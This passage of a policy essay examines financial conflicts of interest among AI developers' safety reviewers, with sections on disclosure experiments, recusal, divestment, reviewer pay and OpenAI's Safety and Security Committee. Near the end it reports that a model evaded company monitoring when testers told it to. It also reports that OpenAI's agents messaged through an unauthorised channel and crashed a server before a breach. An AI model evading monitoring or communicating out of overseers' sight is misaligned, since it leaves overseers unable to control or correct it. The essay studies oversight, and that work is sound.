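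A lasting relationship with the company probably adds to the bias. Members of a trial monitoring committee return to their hospitals and universities after a meeting, and most of their income does not depend on the drug's maker, whereas an AI reviewer goes back to work with the people who built the model. The closest parallels in the research are auditors with a close client relationship and FDA committee members who had served on an advisory board only for the drug's maker. Both groups showed some of the clearest signs of bias. Most AI employees also have an exclusive tie, in Pham-Kanter's sense, because their salary and equity come from a single developer.

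It is harder to compare how directly members' decisions affect the value of their own shares. In the FDA-funded study *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, Golec and Vernon (2009) examined share prices around committee meetings in 2006. Ten of the meetings concerned specific products and affected 12 companies whose shares they could track. The price changes were mostly weak, which suggests that a member's vote had little effect on the value of their own shares.

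That inference is flawed, though, because share prices respond to surprises. If investors are 90% sure that a committee will support a drug, the maker's share price will barely move if the committee does so but might collapse if it votes no. A member deciding how to vote would care about the difference between those two outcomes, which the small reaction to the expected one doesn't measure. Similarly, an uneventful AI launch may leave the developer's share price unchanged even if an unexpected delay would have cut it by several per cent.

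An AI reviewer can also have more influence over the result than an FDA committee member. FDA committees had a median of nine members and four voting consultants, and the agency made the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO normally approve a release together.

Excluding people with conflicts seldom changed an FDA committee's recommendation, partly because most members had no conflict and could outvote those who did. All members of OpenAI's SAG, however, are company staff, so excluding everyone with a financial tie to the company would leave nobody. Even a small bias could matter in such a group, because its members have roughly the same interests.

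Going by the auditing research, bias should be greatest where test results are ambiguous, as OpenAI's early results for Astra were. But OpenAI paused work on that model despite a large financial interest in releasing it.

Developers could test their own reviewers fairly cheaply. They could remove the model's name from an old safety report, change enough details to disguise it, and give it to both employees and outside experts with similar knowledge. They would tell half of each group that their own company or client had built the model, and the other half that a competitor had. If employees were more lenient when they thought the model was their own company's, that would be evidence of bias from affiliation. Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings could then help show whether owning shares adds to that bias, although people who joined early tend to own more and may trust the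 company more for other reasons.

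## What disclosure can and cannot do

Some people avoid a conflict of interest if they would have to declare it. Disclosure does much less to protect people whose adviser keeps the conflict, and in one well-known experiment it made the advice worse. Most reviewers at AI developers can't easily avoid owning shares, because shares are part of their pay. Neither California's nor New York's AI safety law requires developers to report their reviewers' shareholdings, and the EU's code of practice doesn't appear to either. A good disclosure form could still reveal useful facts, such as a reviewer's plan to sell shares soon after a launch.

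### Who would read it

A reviewer's colleagues are in the best position to spot a weak argument, because they have seen the same test results. If they know that a member has an unusual stake, they can question that member harder or ask someone else to present the evidence. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA intended trial committees to know about their members' minor ties in the same way.

People who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest may be reluctant to reject the advice. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which, after an adviser disclosed a conflict, people worried that rejecting the advice would signal distrust. *The burden of disclosure* (2013), by the same researchers, reports six earlier experiments in which disclosure could reduce trust in the advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to help the adviser.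 This pressure may be stronger in a review body, where the person disclosing could be a friend or a manager.

A board or regulator can do more with the information, such as keeping the member out of a decision, ordering a second review, or comparing members' holdings with their recommendations over several releases. A board can also check much of what reviewers declare against the company's share records. But some of Anthropic's directors have large stakes, so its trustees, who own no shares, would be better suited to review the disclosures.

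The public can't question a reviewer or examine an unreleased model. It can respond to a disclosure only by trusting the company's conclusion less, and people don't reliably do that. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of doctors' declarations, describes American research in which patients received letters about their doctors' conflicts of interest. The patients felt better able to judge the effect on their care, but their trust in doctors did not change overall. Of those who remembered the letter three months later, about a fifth said they trusted their doctor more.

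Publication also puts reviewers at risk, because an employee whose name and fortune are public could be harassed or targeted by people trying to steal the company's models.

### The coin jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when an adviser has to disclose a conflict of interest. Cain gives the details in a dissertation with the same title. The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them, the estimators, to guess the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators.

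Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and less for a worse one. In one group, the researchers paid advisers on the same scale and told the estimators so. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further an estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. The researchers told estimators about this in only one of these two groups, with a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Every adviser also gave the researchers a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

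| Group | Adviser's suggestion | Amount above adviser's private estimate | Estimator's average error | Estimator's pay per round | Adviser's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers paid for accurate guesses | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1.64 | $1.69 |
| Advisers paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 | $1.59 | $1.50 |
| Advisers paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 | $1.25 | $1.86 |

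Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. It raised their average suggestion by $4, but the gap between their suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. The estimators therefore made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more, although the differences in pay fell just short of statistical significance.

Cain suggests two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may have inflated their figures because they expected estimators to discount them. They may also have felt it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

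Estimators may have corrected too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that whoever supplied the figures wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A review body could reduce this problem by having members write down their own risk estimates before they hear anyone else's.

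A flaw in the jar experiment is that students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice often moved them closer to the truth. This is probably why an undisclosed conflict did not harm accuracy. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose it about $255,000. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the jar experiment.

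Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the experiments that favour disclosure are unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, suggests instead that results vary because disclosure draws attention to the norms of a setting. It can reduce bias where people believe clients come first and increase it where they believe self-interest does.

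An AI reviewer should be less likely to exaggerate than the students were, because the reviewer isn't anonymous and colleagues can check a written recommendation against the test results. Moral licensing seems the more plausible risk. A reviewer who has declared $5 million of shares might feel that the chief executive has been warned, and become less careful about their own bias.

### When people can refuse the conflict

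The students in the jar experiment couldn't turn down the payments that created their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that choice. The advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. Their partners saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the number filled in, earning $5 if they came within ten.

In the first experiment, all 97 advisers earned more if their partner guessed too high. Disclosure again made the advice less accurate: advisers who had to disclose this incentive overstated the number of dots by 92 on average, compared with 29 for those who didn't have to.

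In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if their partner guessed accurately or $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would learn of their choice, 63% chose the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose their choice, 33% did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to eight, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, mandatory disclosure reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%. The share was 23% when disclosure was voluntary and advisers knew that their partners would be told if they kept silent.

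Research on doctors also suggests that disclosure can change behaviour. In 2009 Massachusetts began a policy of publishing drug companies' payments to physicians. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescriptions by 5,730 physicians there and in four other states over 48 months. Massachusetts physicians prescribed significantly fewer brand-name drugs after the policy began. The change started before the state released any data, so patients reading about the payments can't have caused it. Some physicians may have changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared physicians in counties along the state's border and also found a fall in all three classes of drug it studied.

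The evidence on the payments themselves is weaker. A national disclosure law extended publication to every state, and the data went online in 2014. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) tracked $100 million of payments by makers of diabetes drugs and found no significant change on average. Payments may have risen for the physicians who prescribed the most. In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) found that four large companies bought meals for fewer physicians after the national law, but they found no significant change in travel payments in their main analysis. Each of their comparisons used only 16 observations.

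Disclosure may also have the least effect on the people with the most at stake. *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of Chao and Larkin's work, reports no significant change among the physicians who received the most from drug companies. Its figures differ somewhat from those in the published abstract.

A doctor can refuse a free lunch much more easily than an AI employee can refuse shares that make up a large part of their pay. Disclosure is therefore more likely to deter reviewers from optional ties, such as buying extra shares or investing in a supplier. Sah's (2023) review, *The paradox of disclosure*, likewise concludes that the effect depends critically on how disclosure changes advisers' behaviour. If a developer let reviewers choose cash instead of shares, disclosure could also deter them from taking the shares.

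### What is public in December 2026

Outsiders can't look up most reviewers' holdings, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't name the SAG's members or the RSO in their safety policies.

US securities law requires detailed disclosure about a few people. Directors and senior officers of a listed company such as Anthropic must report their holdings and normally report any trade within two business days. The company must also report each quarter whether any of them has adopted or ended a prearranged plan to trade its shares. These rules depend on rank, so they can cover a director who has no part in most releases but miss an employee who advises on every one. OpenAI is still privately held, so its executives don't file these reports on its shares.

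California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must document the company's governance structures, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the report's required contents, including summaries of the risk assessments and a description of any third-party involvement. A developer can meet these requirements by describing a committee without naming its members or disclosing their financial holdings.

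The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It requires large developers to disclose some owners, but the thresholds are far too high to cover most reviewers. A private company must list anyone who owns at least 5%, and a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50%. Each Anthropic co-founder's remaining shares amount to about 1.3% of the company, which is below both thresholds.

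The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The code doesn't appear to require developers to disclose reviewers' interests. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to serve as the public summary that the code calls for, and included nothing about those interests.

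A developer could still bind itself to a disclosure rule by putting it in its published framework. If a large developer doesn't follow its framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million under the RAISE Act for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If OpenAI added a rule that SAG members must declare their interests to the board, breaking it could lead to a fine, but that risk might also discourage a company from adding such a rule.

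### A one-page form

The form below is for a fictional reviewer who must advise on a release in February. The last column shows whether each answer should change how much weight a reader gives the reviewer's recommendation.

| Field | Invented answer | Should it change the weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the decision | One of seven members, advisory only | No, but it shows how much the other answers matter |
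| Role in the model | Led part of its training | Yes, the reviewer is judging their own work |
| Equity held, in bands | $1 million to $10 million | Only if other members' bands are very different |
| Share of household wealth | More than half | Somewhat, though it could make the reviewer more cautious |
| Unvested equity and next vesting date | $3 million, next instalment in May | Somewhat, because dismissal would cost the reviewer this money |
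| Planned sales in the next six months | One third of vested shares, in March | Yes, the reviewer could sell before an accident happens |
| Bonus terms | $75,000 if the model launches by 31 March | Yes, a delay would cost the whole bonus |
| Interests in rivals or suppliers | None | No, but a large holding would |
| Who sets the reviewer's pay | Head of the product division | Yes, if that person wants the launch |

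Though much smaller than the shares, the bonus gives the reviewer the same net incentive to release as $5 million of equity did in the earlier illustration. The shares would also lose value in an accident, whereas the reviewer would probably keep the bonus. A developer that asked reviewers to disclose only their shareholdings would miss the incentive from the bonus.

The bands need to be wide enough to protect privacy, but the top one shouldn't start too low. If it were "over $10 million", an engineer with $12 million would be in the same band as a co-founder with $19.7 billion. Bands whose starting points rise tenfold, up to "over $1 billion", would separate them.

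The board should see the whole form. The public could get a summary without names, such as "five of seven members hold more than $10 million, two plan to sell within six months, and one helped train the model". This would still show whether the company had let people with bonuses tied to a launch review it, while avoiding most of the risk to individuals.

### When every member owns shares

Suppose the seven members split five to two in favour of release. If only the five owned shares, a reader would have good reason to look closely at the minority's argument. But if all seven hold between $10 million and $100 million in shares, the disclosure forms give no reason to prefer either side.

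The reader could discount the whole group's judgement instead, but would have to guess by how much. The estimators in the jar experiment knew which way their advisers' incentives pointed and had seen the jar, yet they still corrected too little. Most people reading about an AI release haven't seen the evidence. They already know that employees of AI developers tend to own shares, so they learn little from a form confirming it.

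Researchers face the same problem. Pham-Kanter could estimate how financial ties affected votes on FDA committees because many members had no such ties. In a group where everyone owns shares, a researcher could compare large holdings with small ones, but couldn't measure a bias common to all the members.

Disclosure is more informative when someone recommends against their own interest. If the reviewer in the example advised delay despite the bonus and the planned sale, that would be a strong warning about the model. But readers could recognise the warning only if the developer also recorded each member's recommendation and let readers see it.

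## Recusal, divestment and changes to reviewers' pay

Recusal works well when only a few members of a group have a conflict of interest. Most reviewers at AI developers probably own shares in the company, so recusing every shareholder could leave nobody to review the model. Selling the shares removes the financial incentive, but the reviewer still depends on the same employer. A developer could also keep its employees as reviewers and change how it pays them. Ending bonuses tied to a launch would be the cheapest such change, and making reviewers hold their shares for years could even give them an incentive to be cautious. The EU's code of practice mentions staff incentives but doesn't require any particular kind of pay.

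### How a recusal works

US federal officials have a detailed procedure for handling financial conflicts of interest. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for them to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or any organisation the official serves as a director also count.

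Officials have to notice their own conflicts of interest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of an Education Department employee who goes to a meeting in her supervisor's place. She finds the president of a consulting firm there and realises that the meeting will cover a bulletin her spouse is helping the firm produce. She leaves and tells her supervisor why. She may also tell her colleagues, so that they don't accidentally involve her again.

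As a second check, ethics officials review the financial disclosures that senior officials file and negotiate a remedy for any conflict they find, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure*. Whoever assigns the work can then reassign it.

Recused officials may still know about the matter, because knowledge alone doesn't count as taking part. Giving advice does count, and so does actively supervising a subordinate who is working on it. A recused manager therefore can't direct the decision through a deputy. At Anthropic, the chief executive approves releases with the Responsible Scaling Officer. If he recused himself, almost any employee who replaced him would ultimately report to him, so a director from outside management would be a better substitute.

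An AI developer could adopt a similar procedure. Reviewers would declare their conflicts before seeing any test results, because a reviewer who had already seen the results might recuse themselves to avoid a difficult decision. A trustee or director who owns no shares would decide which conflicts were serious. A recused reviewer could answer factual questions and leave before the discussion, much as a drug company's staff do at a trial committee's open session. A substitute chosen in advance would replace them, so that nobody could choose a replacement based on how that person was likely to vote.

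### One, four or seven shareholders

Suppose a review body has seven members and needs at least four present to make a recommendation. Five favour releasing a model and two favour delay. In the first two rows of the table, all the members who own shares favour release.

| Members who own shares | Members left after recusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | Six | Release, by four votes to two |
| Four | Three | No quorum, though the three would favour delay by two to one |
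| Seven | None | No recommendation |

If only one member owns shares, recusal is easy but doesn't change the result. If four do, the remaining members would reverse the recommendation, but there are too few of them for a quorum. The company could lower the quorum to three, which would let two people decide, or bring in substitutes who own no shares. A company that pays nearly everyone in equity may have few such people.

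When all seven reviewers own shares, either someone with a conflict of interest has to decide or the decision has to go elsewhere. The US Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *United States v. Will* (1980), when it ruled on federal judges' pay although every federal judge had a stake in the answer. It relied on the "rule of necessity", which lets a judge with a conflict hear a case if every other judge would have one too. A developer can't rely on necessity so easily, because it could hire reviewers who own no shares.

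Recusal is still useful for conflicts that only some members have. If all seven members own similar amounts of stock, but one led the model's training and another will get a bonus when it launches, those two can step aside and leave a quorum of five. Their recusal would bring the group closer to the FDA's condition for a drug company's internal safety team, though the group still wouldn't be independent of the company.

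### When federal officials and auditors have to sell

An official who must repeatedly step aside from the main part of the job is of little use in it, so federal rules combine recusal with divestment. Officials can sell the asset voluntarily and return to the work, and an agency can order a sale if the conflict is substantial. Some agencies ban certain investments outright. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, bars certain employees from owning shares in commercial banks, so even $2,000 of bank stock would break its rule.

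Elsewhere, officials can usually keep small holdings. Under the 2009 edition of the regulations, an official may work on a matter involving a particular company if the official, their spouse and their minor children together own no more than $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies involved. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) had raised the limit from $5,000. At Anthropic's offer price, $15,000 would buy 180 shares. The exemption wouldn't cover any OpenAI shares, because they aren't publicly traded.

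The limit applies to a holding's current value, not the price the official paid. If a holding grows from under $15,000 to $17,500, the official must step aside, sell the excess or seek a waiver. A reviewer at a fast-growing AI developer could exceed such a limit without buying more shares.

An agency can grant a waiver if it decides the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. It must do so in writing before the official acts, and it can't base the decision on the official's good character. For members of advisory committees, an agency can instead certify that its need for the person outweighs the conflict. It may consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified who has no conflict. AI developers could make that argument for many of their reviewers, but federal agencies have to make it for each person individually, and the public can request a copy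 of the waiver. *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, a guide for federal employees, describes waivers as generally an option only when no exemption applies and neither recusal nor a sale is reasonable.

The government also reduces the immediate tax cost of selling. Suppose an official's shares were worth $1 million when they received them and are worth $5 million now. At an assumed tax rate of 30%, they would owe $1.2 million on the gain if they sold. If the agency directs them to sell, they can apply for a certificate of divestiture, which defers this tax if they reinvest the proceeds in permitted assets such as a diversified fund. They must get the certificate before selling. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the relief is open to executive branch employees but not to the part-time experts the law calls special government employees.

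AI developers' staff aren't eligible either, so a developer that made its reviewers sell would have to ask Congress for similar relief, compensate them for the tax or leave them to pay it. The reviewer would probably have owed most of this tax eventually, so the real loss is smaller than $1.2 million. The timing of sales also matters, because reviewers often know things about unreleased models that investors don't, and selling on that knowledge could be insider trading. A sale schedule fixed well in advance would reduce this risk.

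Auditors face a stricter rule. Under the US securities regulator's Rule 2-01, an accounting firm isn't independent of a client if anyone on the audit team, or in the chain of command above it, has a direct investment in that client. The rule also covers their immediate families and has no exemption for small holdings. An auditor who owns a client's shares can sell them or work on a different client. An AI developer's reviewers can't switch clients, because every model they review belongs to the same company.

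Both systems have weaknesses. The client still pays the auditor's firm, and prosecutors rarely charge officials over financial conflicts of interest. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement data, lists only two prosecutions under section 208 in fiscal year 2026, which had not ended when TRAC compiled the figure. The low number could mean that officials obey the rule or that breaches are hard to detect.

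### Technology workers and Paul Christiano

Two cases from 2026 show how much recusal depends on the recused person having other work to do. In March, the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) considered Tech Force, a government programme that recruits technology companies' staff for one or two years while they remain on unpaid leave from their employers. The department concluded that members' restricted stock units could, in principle, continue to vest while they worked for the government. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) named OpenAI and xAI among the participating companies.

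The department assumed that these workers would recuse themselves from anything affecting their own company. An engineer on leave from OpenAI can practically do that while modernising a tax agency's software, but recusal would be useless for a member of OpenAI's SAG, whose whole task is to assess OpenAI's models.

The other case is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC. He also advises the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models.

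The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Senior Technical Advisor is his government job title, so the recusal covers his government work, and he remains free to oversee OpenAI's safety decisions as a member of the SSC.

Financial News (2026) describes the recusal more narrowly, as covering government work related to OpenAI, including model evaluations. The Foundation's wording would also bar Christiano from government tests of Anthropic's or Google's models. The broader version makes more sense, since an OpenAI director shouldn't judge a rival's model for the government. Section 208 would probably require him to recuse himself from at least the OpenAI work even if he owned no shares, because officials must treat the interests of an organisation they direct as their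 own.

The arrangement has a drawback, because evaluating frontier models had been a large part of Christiano's work for the government. The government can at least ask other people to evaluate models while he works on something else.

### Five changes to reviewers' pay

A developer that wants its own staff to keep reviewing models can try to reduce their financial stake in the result. The earlier example is useful for comparing the options. In it, the reviewer held $5 million of equity (E), delay would cut the equity's value by 2% (d), and release carried a 1% chance (p) of an accident that would halve that value (L).

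The table applies five changes to that reviewer, one at a time. The fund in the third row has 2% of its money in the developer. The last row starts from a reviewer who also gets $75,000 if the model launches on time.

| Change | Effect on the calculation | Net pull | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $75,000 towards release | 4% |
| Cash replaces all equity | E falls to zero | None | Does not apply |
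| A broad fund replaces all equity | E falls to $100,000 | $1,500 towards release | 4% |
| Reviewer must keep the shares for years | d falls to 0.4% if the company catches up, and p includes later accidents | $5,000 towards delay | 0.8% |
| Reviewer must repay $5 million after an accident | L rises from 50% to 150% | $25,000 towards release | 1.3% |
| Company ends the launch bonus | E, d, p and L stay the same, but a separate $75,000 disappears | Falls from $150,000 to $75,000 towards release | Falls from 7% to 4% |

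Paying reviewers in cash removes their interest in the share price only if they also give up the shares they already have. The cost to the company would be modest. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so replacing it for seven reviewers would cost roughly $10.5 million a year. The reviewers might mind more than the company, because they would miss out on any rise in the share price while their colleagues gained from it. Some of the best candidates would probably prefer a job that still came with equity. Tax is a smaller obstacle for future pay, since US employees already owe income tax on RSUs when they receive the shares.

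A reviewer could get around the change by buying shares on the stock market or through a spouse. The company could also promise the reviewer a large equity grant to be made after they leave the review body, and at OpenAI their departure might be only a year away. A serious rule would cover the whole household and delay new grants for some time after the reviewer's term.

The cash also needs to be secure. The federal regulations give the example of a government engineer who must evaluate Waste Management, a former employer that owes them a pension of $500 a month. The pension isn't a disqualifying interest, because the evaluation is unlikely to affect whether the company pays it. The engineer should still consider whether a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. A reviewer's deferred cash would be more like this pension if the company had to pay it even after dismissing the reviewer.

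A reviewer who swaps company shares for a broad fund can still earn investment returns but has little money tied to any one developer. The fund could even encourage caution, because its investors bear some of the harm that a developer causes to other companies. If an accident cut the value of the whole fund by 5%, the expected loss would be $2,500, compared with $2,000 from a delay.

Swapping shares that have already vested can trigger the tax on gains described above, and lock-up agreements prevent most of Anthropic's staff from swapping quickly. OpenAI's employees have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, unless it buys the shares itself. Reviewers could also defeat the purpose of the swap by choosing a fund full of AI companies. Federal rules address this by letting officials hold any amount in diversified funds but no more than $50,000 in funds that concentrate on the affected industry.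 A blind trust, in which someone else manages the assets without telling the owner what they are, wouldn't help much at first, because the reviewer knows which shares went in and can assume they are still there until the trustee sells them.

**Long holding periods**, like slow vesting, should make reviewers more patient. This is the only option in the table that leaves the reviewer with a financial reason to delay, and only if the company recovers from the delay before the reviewer can sell. If the delay cost the company its lead permanently, d would stay at 2% and the reviewer would still have a financial reason to favour release.

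Employees might find this condition hard to accept. Someone worth $5 million on paper might be unable to buy a house, and could owe income tax on shares they weren't allowed to sell. The company would have to permit enough sales to cover the tax or deliver the shares later. It would also have to stop reviewers from borrowing heavily against the shares or buying contracts that pay out if the price falls. If the restriction ended when someone resigned, a reviewer who was worried about a release could approve it, resign and sell their shares.

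If reviewers had to return past pay after an incident, they could lose more than their shares are worth. In the table, the reviewer loses $2.5 million on the shares and repays another $5 million. The company would probably have to hold that $5 million back for several years, because it would struggle to collect it from someone who had already spent it.

Requiring repayment seems the riskiest of the five. Few experts would stake millions of dollars on a careful judgement that could still turn out wrong, and those who agreed might reject harmless models to protect themselves. They might also have to recover income tax on money they had given back. Worse, everyone who had approved a model would have a reason to hide an incident or argue that the model hadn't caused it. The company could also defeat the purpose by promising to reimburse them. Limiting repayment to reviewers who had concealed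 or ignored evidence would be fairer, but someone independent would have to decide who had done so.

**Ending launch bonuses** is the easiest of the five to recommend. The company could pay the same $75,000 for thorough reviews, whether or not the model launched, with almost no effect on recruitment or tax. This would halve the reviewer's total financial incentive to support a launch, though the incentive from owning shares would remain.

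A company could bring the bonus back under another name, for example by rewarding "teamwork" after a successful launch or promoting the reviewers who raised the fewest objections. Whoever sets reviewers' pay therefore shouldn't be responsible for the product. This separation would also support the other changes, since a reviewer paid entirely in cash may still worry about what a manager thinks.

A sensible combination would be to end launch bonuses for all reviewers, pay the few people with the most say in a release in cash, and require the rest to hold their shares for a long time. The table's figures depend on invented assumptions, so they can't show how much safer this would make any decision.

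### What the EU's code expects

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to addressing these incentives. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign it agree to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for managing serious risks.

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists seven examples of what such a culture might look like. One is giving incentives and enough independence to staff who assess risk, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Others include protecting whistleblowers and surveying staff anonymously. Because these are examples joined by "and/or", a company could sign the code and adopt several of the others without changing its reviewers' pay. The chapter doesn't limit equity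 or mention launch bonuses.

The code is more specific about people's roles. To show that it has allocated responsibilities properly, a company can, among other steps, put a senior executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. That would keep the head of a product division out of the job, but the executive could still own a large stake in the company. Smaller companies can meet a looser version of this condition.

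The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared developers' published frameworks with the code. It found frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Under risk culture, it noted measures such as Anthropic's anonymous reporting channels and OpenAI's sharing of summaries of the SAG's advice with staff. It recorded no rule on reviewers' pay at any of the eight companies.

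Anthropic has since replaced the policy in that comparison, and a company may have pay rules that it doesn't publish. The code requires signatories to keep track of how they manage risk so that they can show the EU's AI Office, on request, that they are following it. The office could use such a request to ask how a signatory pays the people who review its models, and whether any of them earns more if a model launches on time.

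## Putting outsiders on the review body

Outsiders already help oversee safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. They do use their power: a committee of OpenAI board members has twice formally asked the company to delay a model. But these outsiders get most of their information from the developers, and Anthropic's usually see a risk report only after management has approved it. Barring them from owning shares removes one source of bias but leaves several others. The most promising arrangement is probably a mixed body in which employees present the evidence and only outsiders vote.

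### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, one of the four directors leading it was Sam Altman, whose decisions it was meant to check. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI replaced it with an independent committee that didn't include Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that the new committee could supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns.

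Its chair is Zico Kolter, who was then head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, making five members if nobody has left. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", so it could object to a chatbot that harms people's mental health as well as to one that helps to build weapons.

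The committee's powers became harder to take away in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the main conditions. The campaign had criticised OpenAI's original plan, but its statement quotes the terms at length.

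Under those terms, the SSC can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't sit on the company's board. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. If a delay would prevent deaths but cost investors $10 billion, an OpenAI director is supposed to ignore the investors' loss, whereas an Anthropic director has to balance it against the deaths prevented.

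That duty is hard to enforce. A director can sincerely describe many commercial aims, such as staying ahead of rivals, as part of the mission, and nobody could easily show that the share price had influenced the director.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company hadn't pushed back. This is more than anyone has shown for most internal reviewers, but OpenAI hasn't explained which models were involved or how long they were delayed. The length matters because a company might accept a delay of a few days but resist one of several months.

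The committee's part in clearing GPT-6 Astra is unclear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company judged the model's safeguards sufficient, and its *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the evidence on release day, but neither mentions the committee. The committee may well have reviewed the release. Astra followed safety restrictions better than its predecessor, but it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitoring when testers told it to. Careful members could have disagreed about whether to accept that risk or ask for more time.

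### What the committee knows

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the events that preceded the Hugging Face breach. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that the company didn't need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

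Part-time directors can't follow events like these without help. The attorneys general's terms require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation should be able to afford them. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, mostly on charitable work, and ten technical staff at $1 million each would cost 1% of that.

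The committee is also less separate from the company than its place in the Foundation suggests. Before Christiano's appointment, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who was not on the company's board. Christiano, whom the Foundation made a non-voting observer on that board, appears to meet this requirement.

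Directors who sit on both boards have another reason to be careful, because the company's shareholders can dismiss its directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if votes are proportional to shares, removing a director against its wishes would take about nine in ten of the remaining votes. Investors would find that difficult to organise, and they can't use this power against Kolter at all.

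### The Foundation's own stake

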